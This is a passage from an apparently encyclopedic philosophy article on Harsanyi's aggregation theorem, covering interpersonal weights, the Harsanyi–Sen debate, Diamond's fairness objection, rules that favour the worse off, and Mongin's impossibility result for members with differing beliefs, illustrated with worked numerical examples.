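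Weights mean little unless the members' ratings share a common unit. If we double Ana's ratings and halve her weight, every total stays the same. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how Ana's points compare with Chloe's. Peitler and Schlag's rescaling is one way to decide this, and is equivalent to giving the original ratings weights of 1/7, 1/2 and 1/3.

Philosophers disagree about whether the theorem supplies these comparisons. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive them from a group ranking we judge fair, while John Broome thought the theorem presupposes them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Jacob Nebel that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. Harsanyi drew an analogy with probability. Someone who makes rational bets acts as if they had assigned a probability to each hypothesis, even when the evidence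 doesn't fix one. Similarly, a group that meets his conditions acts as if it had compared its members' gains and losses. This seems to describe the group's behaviour accurately, but it gives no reason to think the comparisons are correct.

To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality: an outcome gets neither better nor worse if people trade places. Swapping Ann's and Bob's positions then leaves the total unchanged, so their utility functions must be the same apart from a constant. The principle makes sense only if we can compare people's levels of well-being.

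Harsanyi gave another argument, based on an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the group. If the residents' ratings are on a common scale, this observer's expected utility is the equal-weight total divided by three, which is 5 for the park, about 4.7 for the library and 4 for the clinic. The equal chances are an ethical assumption, although the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that the average follows "without any additional ethical postulates". The observer must already be able to compare being Ana with a park to being Chloe with a clinic.

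Harsanyi's theorem takes a single profile as given, so it allows the weights to change when people change their minds. Chloe's weight, for example, could change along with her opinion of the library. Sen thought that a proper derivation of utilitarianism should exclude this. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, supplied a version of the theorem that does. It covers rules that return a group ranking for every possible profile of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If these rankings obey expected utility theory and respect unanimous indifference, and if the ranking of any two lotteries depends only on members' utilities from those two, then a single set of weights works for every profile.

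Fixed weights, however, are reasonable only if larger ratings mean that a member has more at stake. Doubling all of Ana's ratings leaves her preferences unchanged, but with a fixed weight it doubles her influence.

### Utility and well-being

Harsanyi saw his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the overall good is the sum of people's well-being. Sen replied that the theorem is about numbers that describe how people choose between gambles, not about well-being. These choices may reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as how good the outcomes are for them. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote his complaint that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of.

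Suppose, for example, that each resident's well-being is the square root of their utility. The residents are then risk-seeking about well-being. They would choose an even chance of a well-being of 10 or 0 over a certain well-being of 7, because the gamble has an expected utility of 50 and the certain option has a utility of 49. The park still has the highest total utility, but the library gives the residents the most total well-being, about 6.42 compared with 6.05 for the park and 6 for the clinic.

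John Weymark developed the objection further in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, a chapter first published in 1991. He argued that whether the group's function is linear has no significance. If we recorded the square root of every rating instead, each resident's ranking of the projects would stay the same, and so would the committee's preferences. But the committee's formula would now add up the squares of the recorded numbers, so it would still be additive but no longer linear.

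The objection matters less for claims about what a group prefers than for claims about what is good for it. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the natural scale for relating the group's preferences about risk to its members' preferences about risk. A conclusion about the members' good also requires a link between that utility and well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss one candidate for this link, Bernoulli's hypothesis, which holds that one prospect is better for a person than another if its expected well-being is higher. If this is true, utility rises in a straight line with well-being, and the theorem supports a weighted sum of well-being. If people should instead be cautious with their own well-being, utility rises more slowly as well-being increases, and the result is prioritarianism. The theorem therefore ties the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. Broome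 points out that Bernoulli's hypothesis looks implausible at first, because it implies that an even chance of doubling or losing all one's well-being is just as good as keeping what one has.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves responds that Sen and Weymark's question has no definite answer. She imagines a team storing cube-shaped packages. Someone asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the face area or twice the volume. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger, but ordinary talk about size doesn't determine which of these measures is correct.

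Greaves thinks "well-being" was similarly indefinite before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, and even that a hundred dollars helps a poor person more than a rich one, without settling on an exact scale. On her account, Harsanyi in effect proposed a scale that fits what people already said, and showed that weighted utilitarianism is true on that scale if his premises hold. She accepts that this doesn't determine the weights.

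Well-being can be measured in other ways. Health economists ask how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in another, which assumes that well-being adds up over time. One could also count the smallest noticeable steps in pleasure, or look for a physical quantity in the brain that pleasure depends on. If several such methods fit ordinary usage equally well but give different results, that supports Greaves's view that the word "well-being" had no exact meaning. It also limits what Harsanyi gains from his choice of scale, because on another scale the group's good might not be a weighted sum of its members' well-being.

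Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer Sen on his own terms by starting with a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of well-being and ranks riskless outcomes by its sum. They then assume that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must follow a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. But it also ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of well-being. If people's well-being can vary independently and continuously, the two sums can rank all these outcomes the same way only if each person's well-being is a linear function of their utility. So anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions, even if they didn't start out as a utilitarian, must rank options by a weighted sum of well-being.

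Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the utilitarian ranking can be extended. A utilitarian might believe that the residents' well-being is the square root of their utility. On this view, the playground produces about 6.19 units of well-being, and the coin toss between the park and the clinic produces 6.02 on average. A utilitarian who maximises expected well-being would then have to rank the playground higher, even though all three residents are indifferent between the two. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they know of no utilitarian who would defend rejecting the extension as irrelevant to utilitarian ethics, though they accept that someone might reject Harsanyi's conditions. Their argument therefore shows what a utilitarian who accepts those conditions must believe about well-being, but not that a utilitarian should accept them.

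Greaves objects that their argument assumes there is already a definite measure of well-being, which she denies. On a separate point, Weymark agreed in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he didn't accept Broome and Risse's proposal as a full answer.

### Groups that are almost unanimous in their effects

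Real committees sometimes depart a little from what all their members want. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that small departures don't destroy Harsanyi's result. Suppose that whenever every member finds *x* at least as good as *y*, the group's utility from *x* is at most *ε* below its utility from *y*:

*W*(*x*) ≥ *W*(*y*) − *ε*

Then some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights and possibly an added constant, is always within *ε*/2 of the group's utility. The converse also holds. When *ε* is zero, this is Harsanyi's theorem.

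A case adapted from Nascimento shows how the approximation works. Two members care only about whether the first of three outcomes happens, so both are indifferent between the second and the third. One wants the first outcome and the other doesn't. The group gives the three outcomes utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1, so it departs from the members' unanimous indifference by 0.1. The member who dislikes the first outcome has utilities of 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying these by 0.9 and adding 0.05 gives 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, each within 0.05 of the group's utility for that outcome.

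If the group instead gave the second outcome a utility of 0, its departure from unanimity would be as large as its whole range of utilities. Any possible approximation would then be no better than giving every outcome the same score.

Two sets of utilities can be close and still lead to different choices. With equal weights, the park leads the library by one point, so an error of half a point in each score could produce a tie. The size of *ε* is meaningful only relative to the range of the group's utilities, since multiplying those utilities by ten also multiplies *ε* by ten.

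### Members who can't decide

Expected utility theory also requires every member to be able to compare every pair of options, which many people can't do. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, drop this requirement for both the members and the group. Each member, like the group, has a set of utility functions instead of one, and considers one lottery at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. They reserve judgment when one lottery has higher expected utility under some functions and lower under others.

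Suppose Ana is unsure how much she would use the park, and could rate it anywhere from 5 to 11. She still rates the library at 6 and the clinic at 4. She prefers both the library and the park to the clinic, but she can't compare the two. If Ben's and Chloe's ratings are definite and everyone has equal weight, the park's total could be anything from 9 to 15, while the library's is 14 and the clinic's is 12. A committee that takes all of Ana's possible ratings into account ranks the library above the clinic but doesn't rank the park against either.

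The usual Pareto principle doesn't require the committee to be so careful. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed in 2015 that, in this setting, the principle makes each of the group's utility functions a weighted sum of members' utility functions, one from each member. But the group can ignore other combinations, so the committee could use only Ana's rating of 11 and declare the park the winner, although Ana has not made up her mind.

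Kurata and Nakamura therefore add the principle that if no member thinks one lottery is at least as good as another, the group must not think so either. If all the members' utility functions rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way, this principle holds exactly when every combination of members' functions has a corresponding weighted sum in the group's set. If all the members have the same set of utility functions, the two principles together require the group to have that set too, apart from differences of scale, so the group can't rank lotteries that the members can't rank.

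The weights can still differ from one combination to another, and some can be zero. A committee that copied Ben would satisfy both principles. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that when members also have different beliefs about probabilities, in almost all cases only one member can have a positive weight under the new principle.

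## Why might the right aggregate not be a weighted sum?

A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Dev and Ella, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The hospital could give the kidney to Dev or toss a coin to decide. Many people think the toss is better, because it gives Ella a fair chance. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) uses this case to restate an objection that Diamond raised against Harsanyi's theorem in 1967.

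Let a patient's utility be 1 with the kidney and 0 without it.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss: Dev | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss: Ella | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Direct award: Dev | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Direct award: Ella | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the hospital uses a weighted sum, the score for giving the kidney to Dev is Dev's weight, and the score for giving it to Ella is Ella's weight. The score for the coin toss is the average of the two. An average never exceeds the larger of two numbers, so the hospital can't prefer the toss to both direct awards. If the weights are equal, all three options have the same score and the hospital is indifferent.

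Replacing the sum with another formula doesn't help if the hospital still scores each outcome first and then averages the scores for heads and tails. Giving the kidney to Dev is as good as giving it to Ella, so heads and tails get the same score, and the toss scores no higher than giving the kidney to either of them outright. Bradley and Stefánsson trace the problem to state dominance, the principle that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out. Expected utility theory implies state dominance, but so do many weaker theories of choice, so anyone who prefers the toss has to reject those theories too.

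The example also assumes more about utility than a sum does. According to Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), Sen's first response was that the example is compelling only if we can compare the two people's levels of utility, whereas a sum requires comparing only gains and losses. If Ella were better off without a kidney than Dev would be with one, a coin toss would not be obviously fair.

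People also defend lotteries on these grounds in real cases where lives are at stake. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said that those in the boat should have drawn lots, because only some such method puts people with equal rights "upon an equal footing". He added that lots guard against partiality and oppression. This second reason is compatible with the weighted sum, since a group that adds up utilities can use lots to prevent corrupt decisions with bad results. But Diamond argues that the toss is better even if nobody would abuse the power to choose.

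### Epstein and Segal's quadratic rule

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, worked out what sort of aggregate a group should use if it agrees with Diamond. They keep Harsanyi's assumption that the members obey expected utility theory. They also keep the strict form of his unanimity premise, the one that makes every weight in his theorem positive. The group's preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. In place of the independence axiom, Epstein and Segal put two conditions about pairs of lotteries between which the group is indifferent:

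- Randomisation preference: if one member strictly prefers the first lottery and another strictly prefers the second, the group would rather toss a fair coin between them than have either.
- Mixture symmetry: swapping the probabilities in a mixture of the two lotteries makes no difference to the group.

If the group is indifferent between the two patients, mixture symmetry implies that a one-third chance for Dev and a two-thirds chance for Ella is as good as the reverse. Epstein and Segal argue that preferring one of these would show a bias that contradicts the group's indifference. They stress that the condition applies to chances, not physical mixtures. Someone who likes a bottle of wine and a steak equally should not care which has the two-thirds chance, but may well care whether dinner is two-thirds of a bottle with a third of a steak or the other way round.

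Epstein and Segal proved that a group meets all these conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by a certain kind of quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. Such a function can include the utilities themselves, their squares, and products of two members' utilities. It must rise whenever a member's expected utility rises, and it must give the midpoint between two different but equally good lists of utilities a higher value than either list.

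A simple rule of this kind for two people with positive or zero utilities is:

*W* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₁*u*₂

Giving the kidney to Dev scores 1 + 0 + (1 × 0) = 1. The toss gives each patient an expected utility of one half, so it scores ½ + ½ + (½ × ½) = 1.25. A lottery with chances of one-third and two-thirds scores about 1.22, whichever patient has the better chance. The toss scores higher than giving the kidney to Dev only because the hospital puts expected utilities into the formula. If it scored heads and tails separately, each would get 1, and the toss would have no advantage.

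Symmetry is linked to squares because a quadratic score traces a parabola as the hospital shifts probability from one patient to the other. A parabola with ends at equal height is symmetrical about its middle. Randomisation preference makes that middle a peak rather than a trough.

A committee that adds the square roots of people's expected utilities breaks this symmetry. It is indifferent between giving two people utilities of 4 and 0 and giving them 1 and 1, since both score 2. But it prefers a three-quarters chance of the unequal option and a one-quarter chance of the equal one (about 2.30) to the reverse odds (about 2.19). It isn't clear that this committee is biased, because the two options are not mirror images as Dev's and Ella's claims are. Epstein and Segal accept that any function with the right kind of curve can express a concern for fair chances. Diamond's case therefore supports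 a curved aggregate, but the argument that the aggregate must be quadratic depends on mixture symmetry.

Epstein and Segal also describe a family of quadratic rules that treat all members alike. Under these rules, an option's score rises with average utility and falls with variance. At one extreme, the group multiplies the utilities of each pair of members and adds the products. For the three residents, the library scores (6 × 5) + (6 × 3) + (5 × 3) = 63, the clinic 48 and the park 47. A coin toss between the park and the clinic scores 53.75, more than either but less than the library.

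### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi responded in 1975 by asking whether welfare economists were exempt from the standards of rationality that apply to everyone else. *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (Harsanyi, 1978) similarly calls the postulates of expected utility theory inescapable criteria for policy decisions. Sen replied that this begs the question, because the dispute is about what the standards of rationality are. *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence* (Ma and Safra, 2016) quotes Sen's complaint that a justification of utilitarianism should start "at a place somewhat more distinct from the ultimate destination".

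Sen seems right about this. Mongin and Pivato recall the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother with one present and two children who would rather draw lots than pick a child herself. Few people would call her irrational, so Harsanyi needs an argument against the toss that doesn't start from expected utility theory.

One such argument is that a hospital that prefers tossing a coin would never stop tossing. Suppose the coin comes up for Dev. The hospital still has one kidney and two patients, so if a toss was better than a direct award before, it should be better now. Epstein and Segal answer that the situation has changed, because Ella has had her chance and no longer has an equal claim.

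They show what this requires with an example. Two people must share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth ten points to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth two points, and two units are worth three. The group ranks plans by the product of the two people's expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7 and a product of 49.

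If the group recalculates from scratch after the first person wins the toss, it will abandon the plan, because keeping to it scores 12 × 2 = 24, while giving all the money to the loser scores 10 × 3 = 30. But if the group also counts what each person would have got had the coin landed the other way, the plan still scores 49 and moving the money scores 45.

So the group can be consistent over time, as long as it takes into account past chances that were not realized. But this means that its members' current preferences alone may not determine the group's values. Two groups whose members feel the same about every remaining option can still rank those options differently because of lotteries that are already over.

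Harsanyi also argued that lotteries are unnecessary because the accidents of birth and life history already serve as one. They determine who is healthy, talented or next in line, and he asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer. Few people think, for instance, that a government should use genetic engineering to shuffle everyone's genes for the sake of fairness.

Epstein and Segal agree about the genes but reverse the example. If nature's lottery counts, then on their account a second one makes things worse, because people no longer have equal claims to the best genes. As Sen had noticed, a utilitarian should be indifferent to the reshuffle. Epstein and Segal make the same point about a society that could painlessly swap organs. When someone's kidney fails, the society could pick a healthy person at random and force the two to exchange kidneys. A utilitarian who ignores any other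 effects is indifferent between forcing the exchange and leaving the loss with the person whose kidney failed.

However, Epstein and Segal's theory calls for a coin toss only if society is indifferent between the options, and it doesn't determine whether society should be. Suppose an army must conscript one of two people who differ only in eye colour. If the law has always said that green-eyed people serve, the natural assignment of eye colours was arguably already a fair lottery. Whether society should still be indifferent about whom to draft depends on when the count of past chances begins and what weights people had at that point. The hospital must likewise first decide whether Dev's and Ella's earlier luck bears on their claims.

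Ma and Safra identify more exactly what someone who prefers the toss has to deny. They start from Harsanyi's observer, who faces two kinds of lottery, an imaginary one over which member to be and a real one over what happens. Suppose the observer treats people impartially, defers to each person's preferences when only that person's prospects change, and never finds a mixture worse than the less favoured of two options about which people disagree. If the observer also regards the two kinds of lottery as interchangeable, a weighted sum is the only possible rule. Ma and Safra never assume the independence axiom, so they call the result "quite unexpected". (They settled the order of their own names with a coin.)

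Anyone who strictly prefers the toss must therefore value real chances more than imaginary chances of being someone else. This seems easy to accept, because Ella can complain that the hospital never gave her a chance of getting the kidney, and it would be odd to reply that she might have been Dev.

### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

In reply, Broome accepts the preference for the toss but denies that it conflicts with expected utility theory. On his view, "Dev gets the kidney" is an incomplete description of the outcome, because getting it after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism, just as earning money differs from stealing it. If losing the kidney without having had a chance lowers Ella's utility by 0.2, the direct award has a total of 0.8, while the toss still has a total of 1. The hospital can therefore prefer the toss and still add up utilities.

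Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but say that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, or whether anyone can do so without contradiction. Redescribing them is difficult because the new outcomes contain information about chances. Harsanyi's theorem requires the group to rank every lottery over the possible outcomes. If one outcome is "Ella gets the kidney by winning a fair toss", the group must rank a lottery that is certain to produce it, but a toss that Ella was certain to win wouldn't be fair.

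Broome's reply also supports the weighted sum only if unfairness is bad for somebody. If Ella cares about the kidney but not about how the hospital allocates it, her utility doesn't drop and the totals stay equal. And if there are no limits on redescription, almost any set of choices can be made to fit a weighted sum, so the claim that group values are linear would rule out almost nothing. The reply is most convincing for groups whose members resent being passed over without a chance. For those groups, the weighted sum is right, and Diamond's table left out something their members care about.

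Another way to keep the sum is to let the patients themselves depart from expected utility theory. If a half chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient, rather than 0.5, the toss totals 1.2. Bradley and Stefánsson examine theories that allow this, and find that most of them explain the preference for the toss only under rather special assumptions about people's attitudes to risk. For example, if the patients disliked risk and a half chance were worth only 0.4 to each, the toss would total 0.8 and the hospital should give the kidney to Dev. Yet the toss doesn't seem any less fair when the patients are cautious. Bradley and Stefánsson think the best option is a theory in which people can care about chances for their own sake, which is similar to Broome's.

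### Rules that favour the worse off

A different objection to the weighted sum doesn't involve lotteries at all. The sum chooses the park, which is by far the worst project for Chloe, because Ana likes it so much. Here are the results if the committee takes more account of whoever does badly:

| Rule | Park | Library | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Sum of square roots | 6.05 | 6.42 | 6 |
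| Product | 33 | 90 | 64 |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A score that sums the square roots of people's ratings is additive but not linear. If the group switches from the park to the library, Ana loses five points, which lowers the score by 0.87. Ben and Chloe gain only two points each, but they start from lower ratings, so together they raise the score by 1.24.

The product depends on proportions, so doubling Chloe's rating from 1 to 2 raises it as much as doubling Ana's from 5 to 10. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so when all ratings are positive, the product gives the same ranking as adding the logarithms of the ratings. One advantage of the product is that the committee need not decide how Ana's points compare with Chloe's, because doubling all of Ana's ratings doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged.

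But the product depends on where each person's zero is. If everyone's ratings rise by 20 points, the park scores 31 × 23 × 21 = 14,973 and the library 26 × 25 × 23 = 14,950, so the park wins. The sum of square roots also depends on the zeros, and with that rule a rise of 10 points is enough to put the park ahead. Negative ratings are a worse problem for the product, because two of them multiply to a positive number. Epstein and Segal's simple rule for two people is also a product with the zeros moved, because *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₁*u*₂ equals (1 + *u*₁)(1 + *u*₂) − 1.

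A von Neumann–Morgenstern scale has no natural zero, so a committee that uses either rule has to choose one on other grounds. It might set zero at the level where a life is barely worth living, or at what each resident would get if the committee built nothing. These zeros can lead to different results, and choosing between them is as much an ethical decision as choosing the weights in a sum.

The minimum doesn't need a zero, but it ignores every rating except the lowest. A project that Ana and Ben rated at 100 and Chloe at 3.9 would lose to the clinic. *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) objected that Rawls's theory would force us to discriminate against the legitimate needs of everyone who enjoys any kind of good fortune, including reasonably good health.

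Some less extreme rules still give more weight to people with lower utility. The Gini rule, which comes from the Gini index of inequality, assigns weights by rank in utility, not to particular people. For three people, Mongin and Pivato give the weights as 5/9 for the lowest utility, 3/9 for the middle and 1/9 for the highest. The library and the clinic then tie at 4, and the park gets about 2.8. This is a weighted sum as long as the residents stay in the same order, but when one resident's utility overtakes another's, the two swap weights.

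The strongest reason for going as far as the minimum comes from cases with very large numbers of people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described one in 1998. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To rescue him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks it should do so however many people are watching. A sum doesn't give this result, because the slight disappointment of enough viewers will outweigh Jones's pain. A sum of square roots, or any other additive aggregate, also fails to give it if each extra viewer subtracts the same small amount from the score.

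Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, shows how hard it is to protect people like Jones without going to extremes. Consider a society of six poor people with a utility of 5 and 108 rich people with a utility of 100. It accepts two principles that look moderate:

- It is worth giving ten points to a poor person even if every rich person loses one point.
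- It is worth taking two points from one person if at least three others gain five points each.

The society applies the first principle once for each poor person. The poor rise to 15 and the rich fall to 94. It then applies the second principle six times to each poor person, and each time a different three rich people gain. The poor drop to 3 and the rich recover to 99. Everyone is worse off than at the start, although the society approved of every step.

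A society that adds up utilities avoids the contradiction by rejecting the first principle, and one that uses the minimum utility avoids it by rejecting the second. Sakamoto's compromise also avoids it, by applying the second principle only when a large enough share of the population gains, not just a fixed number of people. But a society's verdict can then change if we make an exact copy of every member. So Scanlon's case counts against the sum, but it counts equally against the milder alternatives, and the rules that handle it have serious problems of their own.

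### Medians and thresholds

The median, the middle figure when everyone's figures are put in order, is such an ordinary non-linear rule that people hardly think of it as a theory of value. The three residents' median ratings are 3 for the park, 5 for the library and 4 for the clinic, so the library wins. If Ana raised her rating of the park from 11 to 1,000, the park's median would still be 3.

Medians are useful when members can exaggerate. Suppose the residents must agree on a budget, and Ana wants to spend $60,000, Ben $20,000 and Chloe $10,000. The mean is $30,000, and Ana can raise it to $40,000 by asking for $90,000. The median stays at $20,000 as long as she asks for at least that much. If everyone prefers amounts closer to their own, no other amount can beat the median in a majority vote.

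A threshold rule gives one answer until support reaches a set level and another from then on. A legislature may need two-thirds of its members to amend a constitution, a jury may need all twelve to convict, and some ant colonies move to a new nest once enough scouts have gathered there. In a chamber of 90 members with a two-thirds rule, the sixtieth vote changes the result, while the thirtieth and the eightieth change nothing. The chamber adds up votes, but its decision isn't proportional to the total.

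These rules violate Harsanyi's conditions. If Ana gains and nobody loses, the median may not move, so the group can be indifferent to the improvement. A two-thirds rule favours the status quo. If we read it as an expression of what the legislature values, the legislature prefers the old law even when every member is indifferent between the old law and the new one.

The widespread use of medians and thresholds is good evidence of how groups make decisions, but weak evidence that their values are non-linear. A legislature can require a two-thirds majority because its members want stable laws, and a committee can use medians because it doesn't trust its members' figures. Either group might still think that the best result is the one with the highest total utility.

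### Applying the rule before or after the lottery

When outcomes are uncertain, rules that favour the worse off must violate either unanimity or expected utility theory, just as the committee adding square roots had to in the playground example. Mongin and Pivato show what this means for equality with two lotteries decided by a fair coin. We will call the lotteries wide and narrow, and the two members Dev and Ella.

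| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide: Dev | 9 | 81 | 45 |
| Wide: Ella | 81 | 9 | 45 |
| Narrow: Dev | 25 | 64 | 44.5 |
| Narrow: Ella | 64 | 25 | 44.5 |

A group that adds the square roots of the outcomes scores the wide lottery at 3 + 9 = 12 whichever way the coin lands, and the narrow one at 5 + 8 = 13. It therefore picks the narrow lottery, although both members prefer the wide one.

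A group that adds the square roots of its members' expected utilities picks the wide lottery, by about 13.42 to 13.34, as the members want. But whichever way the coin lands, the group will then consider that option worse, so it violates state dominance.

The product and the minimum lead to the same dilemma. If the group scores outcomes first, the narrow lottery wins by 1,600 to 729 on the product and by 25 to 9 on the minimum. If it scores expected utilities, the wide one wins by 2,025 to about 1,980 and by 45 to 44.5. All of these rules favour a coin toss for the kidney when applied to expected utilities, but none does when applied to outcomes, since one patient goes without either way. Concern for fair chances and concern for whoever ends up worst off are therefore different objections to the weighted sum, and they can conflict. In an example from Adler and Sanchirico, one option gives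 two people 3 and 1 for certain, and another gives 4 to one and 0 to the other on the toss of a coin. The toss makes their prospects equal but their final positions less equal. Adler and Sanchirico give priority to final positions, arguing that policymakers should care about "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

Harsanyi thought that anyone who found the sum too inegalitarian should give up his unanimity premise and keep the rationality premises. He meant this as a warning, but there is some reason to do it. Dev and Ella each prefer the wide lottery because each looks only at their own prospects. The group knows that one of them will end up at 9, even though it doesn't know which. Their shared preference doesn't reflect this, so it is not obvious that the group should defer to it.

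This defence doesn't cover every case in which a group that adds square roots overrules its members. Suppose Dev and Ella can choose between a coin flip that gives each of them 16 on heads and 0 on tails, and a certain 7 each. Both prefer the gamble, which has an expected utility of 8 for each of them and leaves them equal either way. But the group refuses it, because its average score is 4 and the certain option scores about 5.29. Adding square roots makes the group more cautious than its members, as well as egalitarian.

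The economist Marc Fleurbaey separated the two in 2010. His rule replaces each outcome with the equal distribution that the group considers just as good, and then averages those levels. With square roots, utilities of 9 and 81 are as good as 36 each, and utilities of 25 and 64 are as good as 42.25 each, so the group still picks the narrow lottery over the wide one. But when everyone faces the same gamble, the equal level is what each person gets, and the group accepts the gamble that Dev and Ella both want. Fleurbaey proved that only rules of this form respect state dominance and also respect unanimity both when nothing is uncertain and when all members share the same risk. This is probably the most defensible way to give priority to the worse off, since the group overrules its members only where chance could leave them unequal. It doesn't satisfy Diamond, however, because it still ranks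 the toss for the kidney and the direct award equally.

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1997 that can satisfy both concerns. The group uses several sets of weights, each with a weight for every person on each side of the coin, and scores an option by its lowest weighted sum. In Mongin and Pivato's example, with four sets of weights, the direct award scores 0.3 and the toss 0.4. A lottery that gives both patients a kidney on heads and gives neither patient one on tails scores 0.5.

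The group then prefers the toss to the direct award, which violates state dominance. It also prefers that the patients share the same luck rather than toss for a single kidney. Each patient has a half chance either way and is indifferent between the two, so this preference violates unanimity. Someone who finds both preferences reasonable has to give up both of Harsanyi's premises about the group. They must then explain, as Mongin and Pivato point out, where the sets of weights come from.

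## What happens when members disagree about facts as well as values?

In Harsanyi's theorem, everyone agrees on the probabilities. If the residents toss a fair coin to choose between the park and the clinic, Ana, Ben and Chloe all give each project a 50 per cent chance. Suppose they instead build the park if next winter is dry and the clinic if it is wet. Ana thinks a dry winter has a probability of 80 per cent, Ben 50 per cent and Chloe 20 per cent. On their original ratings, the plan has an expected utility of 9.6 for Ana, 3.5 for Ben and 3.4 for Chloe, for a total of 16.5.

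That is more than the park's 15 or the clinic's 12, although the plan can only produce one or the other. A group with a single probability for a dry winter could not value the plan above 15, because the plan's expected utility would be an average of 15 and 12. Harsanyi's proof therefore fails when members have different beliefs, since the sum of their expected utilities is no longer the expected utility of any one agent.

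### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use a duel to show how strange the resulting agreements can be. Two gentlemen agree to fight, though either can back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If a man believes he will win with probability *p*, his expected utility from the duel is *p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Each man is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight.

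The two men's chances of winning can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so their beliefs can't both be right. If they had the same beliefs, at least one of them would back out. If their utilities count equally, the duel has a total utility of −4 whoever wins, compared with 0 for staying at home. A group that adds up their utilities will therefore reject the duel whatever it believes about their skill, even though both men want it. Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that this sort of agreement is no reason to approve of the duel, not that society should forbid it.

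Philippe Mongin used the term spurious unanimity for cases where people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he wrote in 1997, he imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens would welcome the end of the old way of life, and expect the bridge to end it by bringing in many foreign goods and people. The others love the old way of life, and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat this as a case for funding it. In his view, the fact that people prefer something doesn't by itself give an outsider a reason to prefer it too. The outsider has to look at their reasons, which in this case conflict.

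Mongin criticizes the Pareto principle, not democracy. He accepts that a unanimous vote can make a decision legitimate even when the voters had different motives. So the citizens may be entitled to their bridge, even though their agreement is poor evidence that it would be good for them.

### Mongin's impossibility result

Suppose Ana thinks the river has a 70 per cent chance of flooding next year, and Ben thinks 40 per cent. Their committee has to choose between two options that affect only Ana. One gives her a unit of utility if the river floods and nothing otherwise, and the other gives her 0.7 units for certain. Ana is indifferent, and so is Ben, because neither option affects him. If the committee respects their unanimous indifference and gives Ana any weight, its probability of a flood must be 70 per cent.

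But the committee might also have to choose between a unit for Ben if the river floods and 0.4 units for him whatever happens. By the same reasoning, its probability of a flood must be 40 per cent. The committee can't hold both probabilities, so it has to ignore either Ana or Ben.

Mongin (1995) proved the general result in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*. He assumed that the members and the group all follow the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person's choices reveal one set of probabilities and one utility function. When the members' beliefs and tastes both vary enough, such a group cannot respect every unanimous preference without a dictator. If the group has to follow its members only when they all strictly prefer an option, it must copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. No rule works if the group also has to adopt a member's preference whenever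 nobody else objects.

Variation is not "enough" when one member's beliefs or tastes are just a mixture of the others'. According to *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993), the working-paper version, rules without a dictator may still be possible in some of those cases. They are also possible when members have identical beliefs, and the result is then Harsanyi's weighted sum. Mongin and Pivato show that if members instead have identical tastes, the group's probabilities must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities.

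Except in special cases, a group without a dictator has to give up part of the Pareto principle, part of its rationality, or the use of fixed weights.

### Respecting only some agreements

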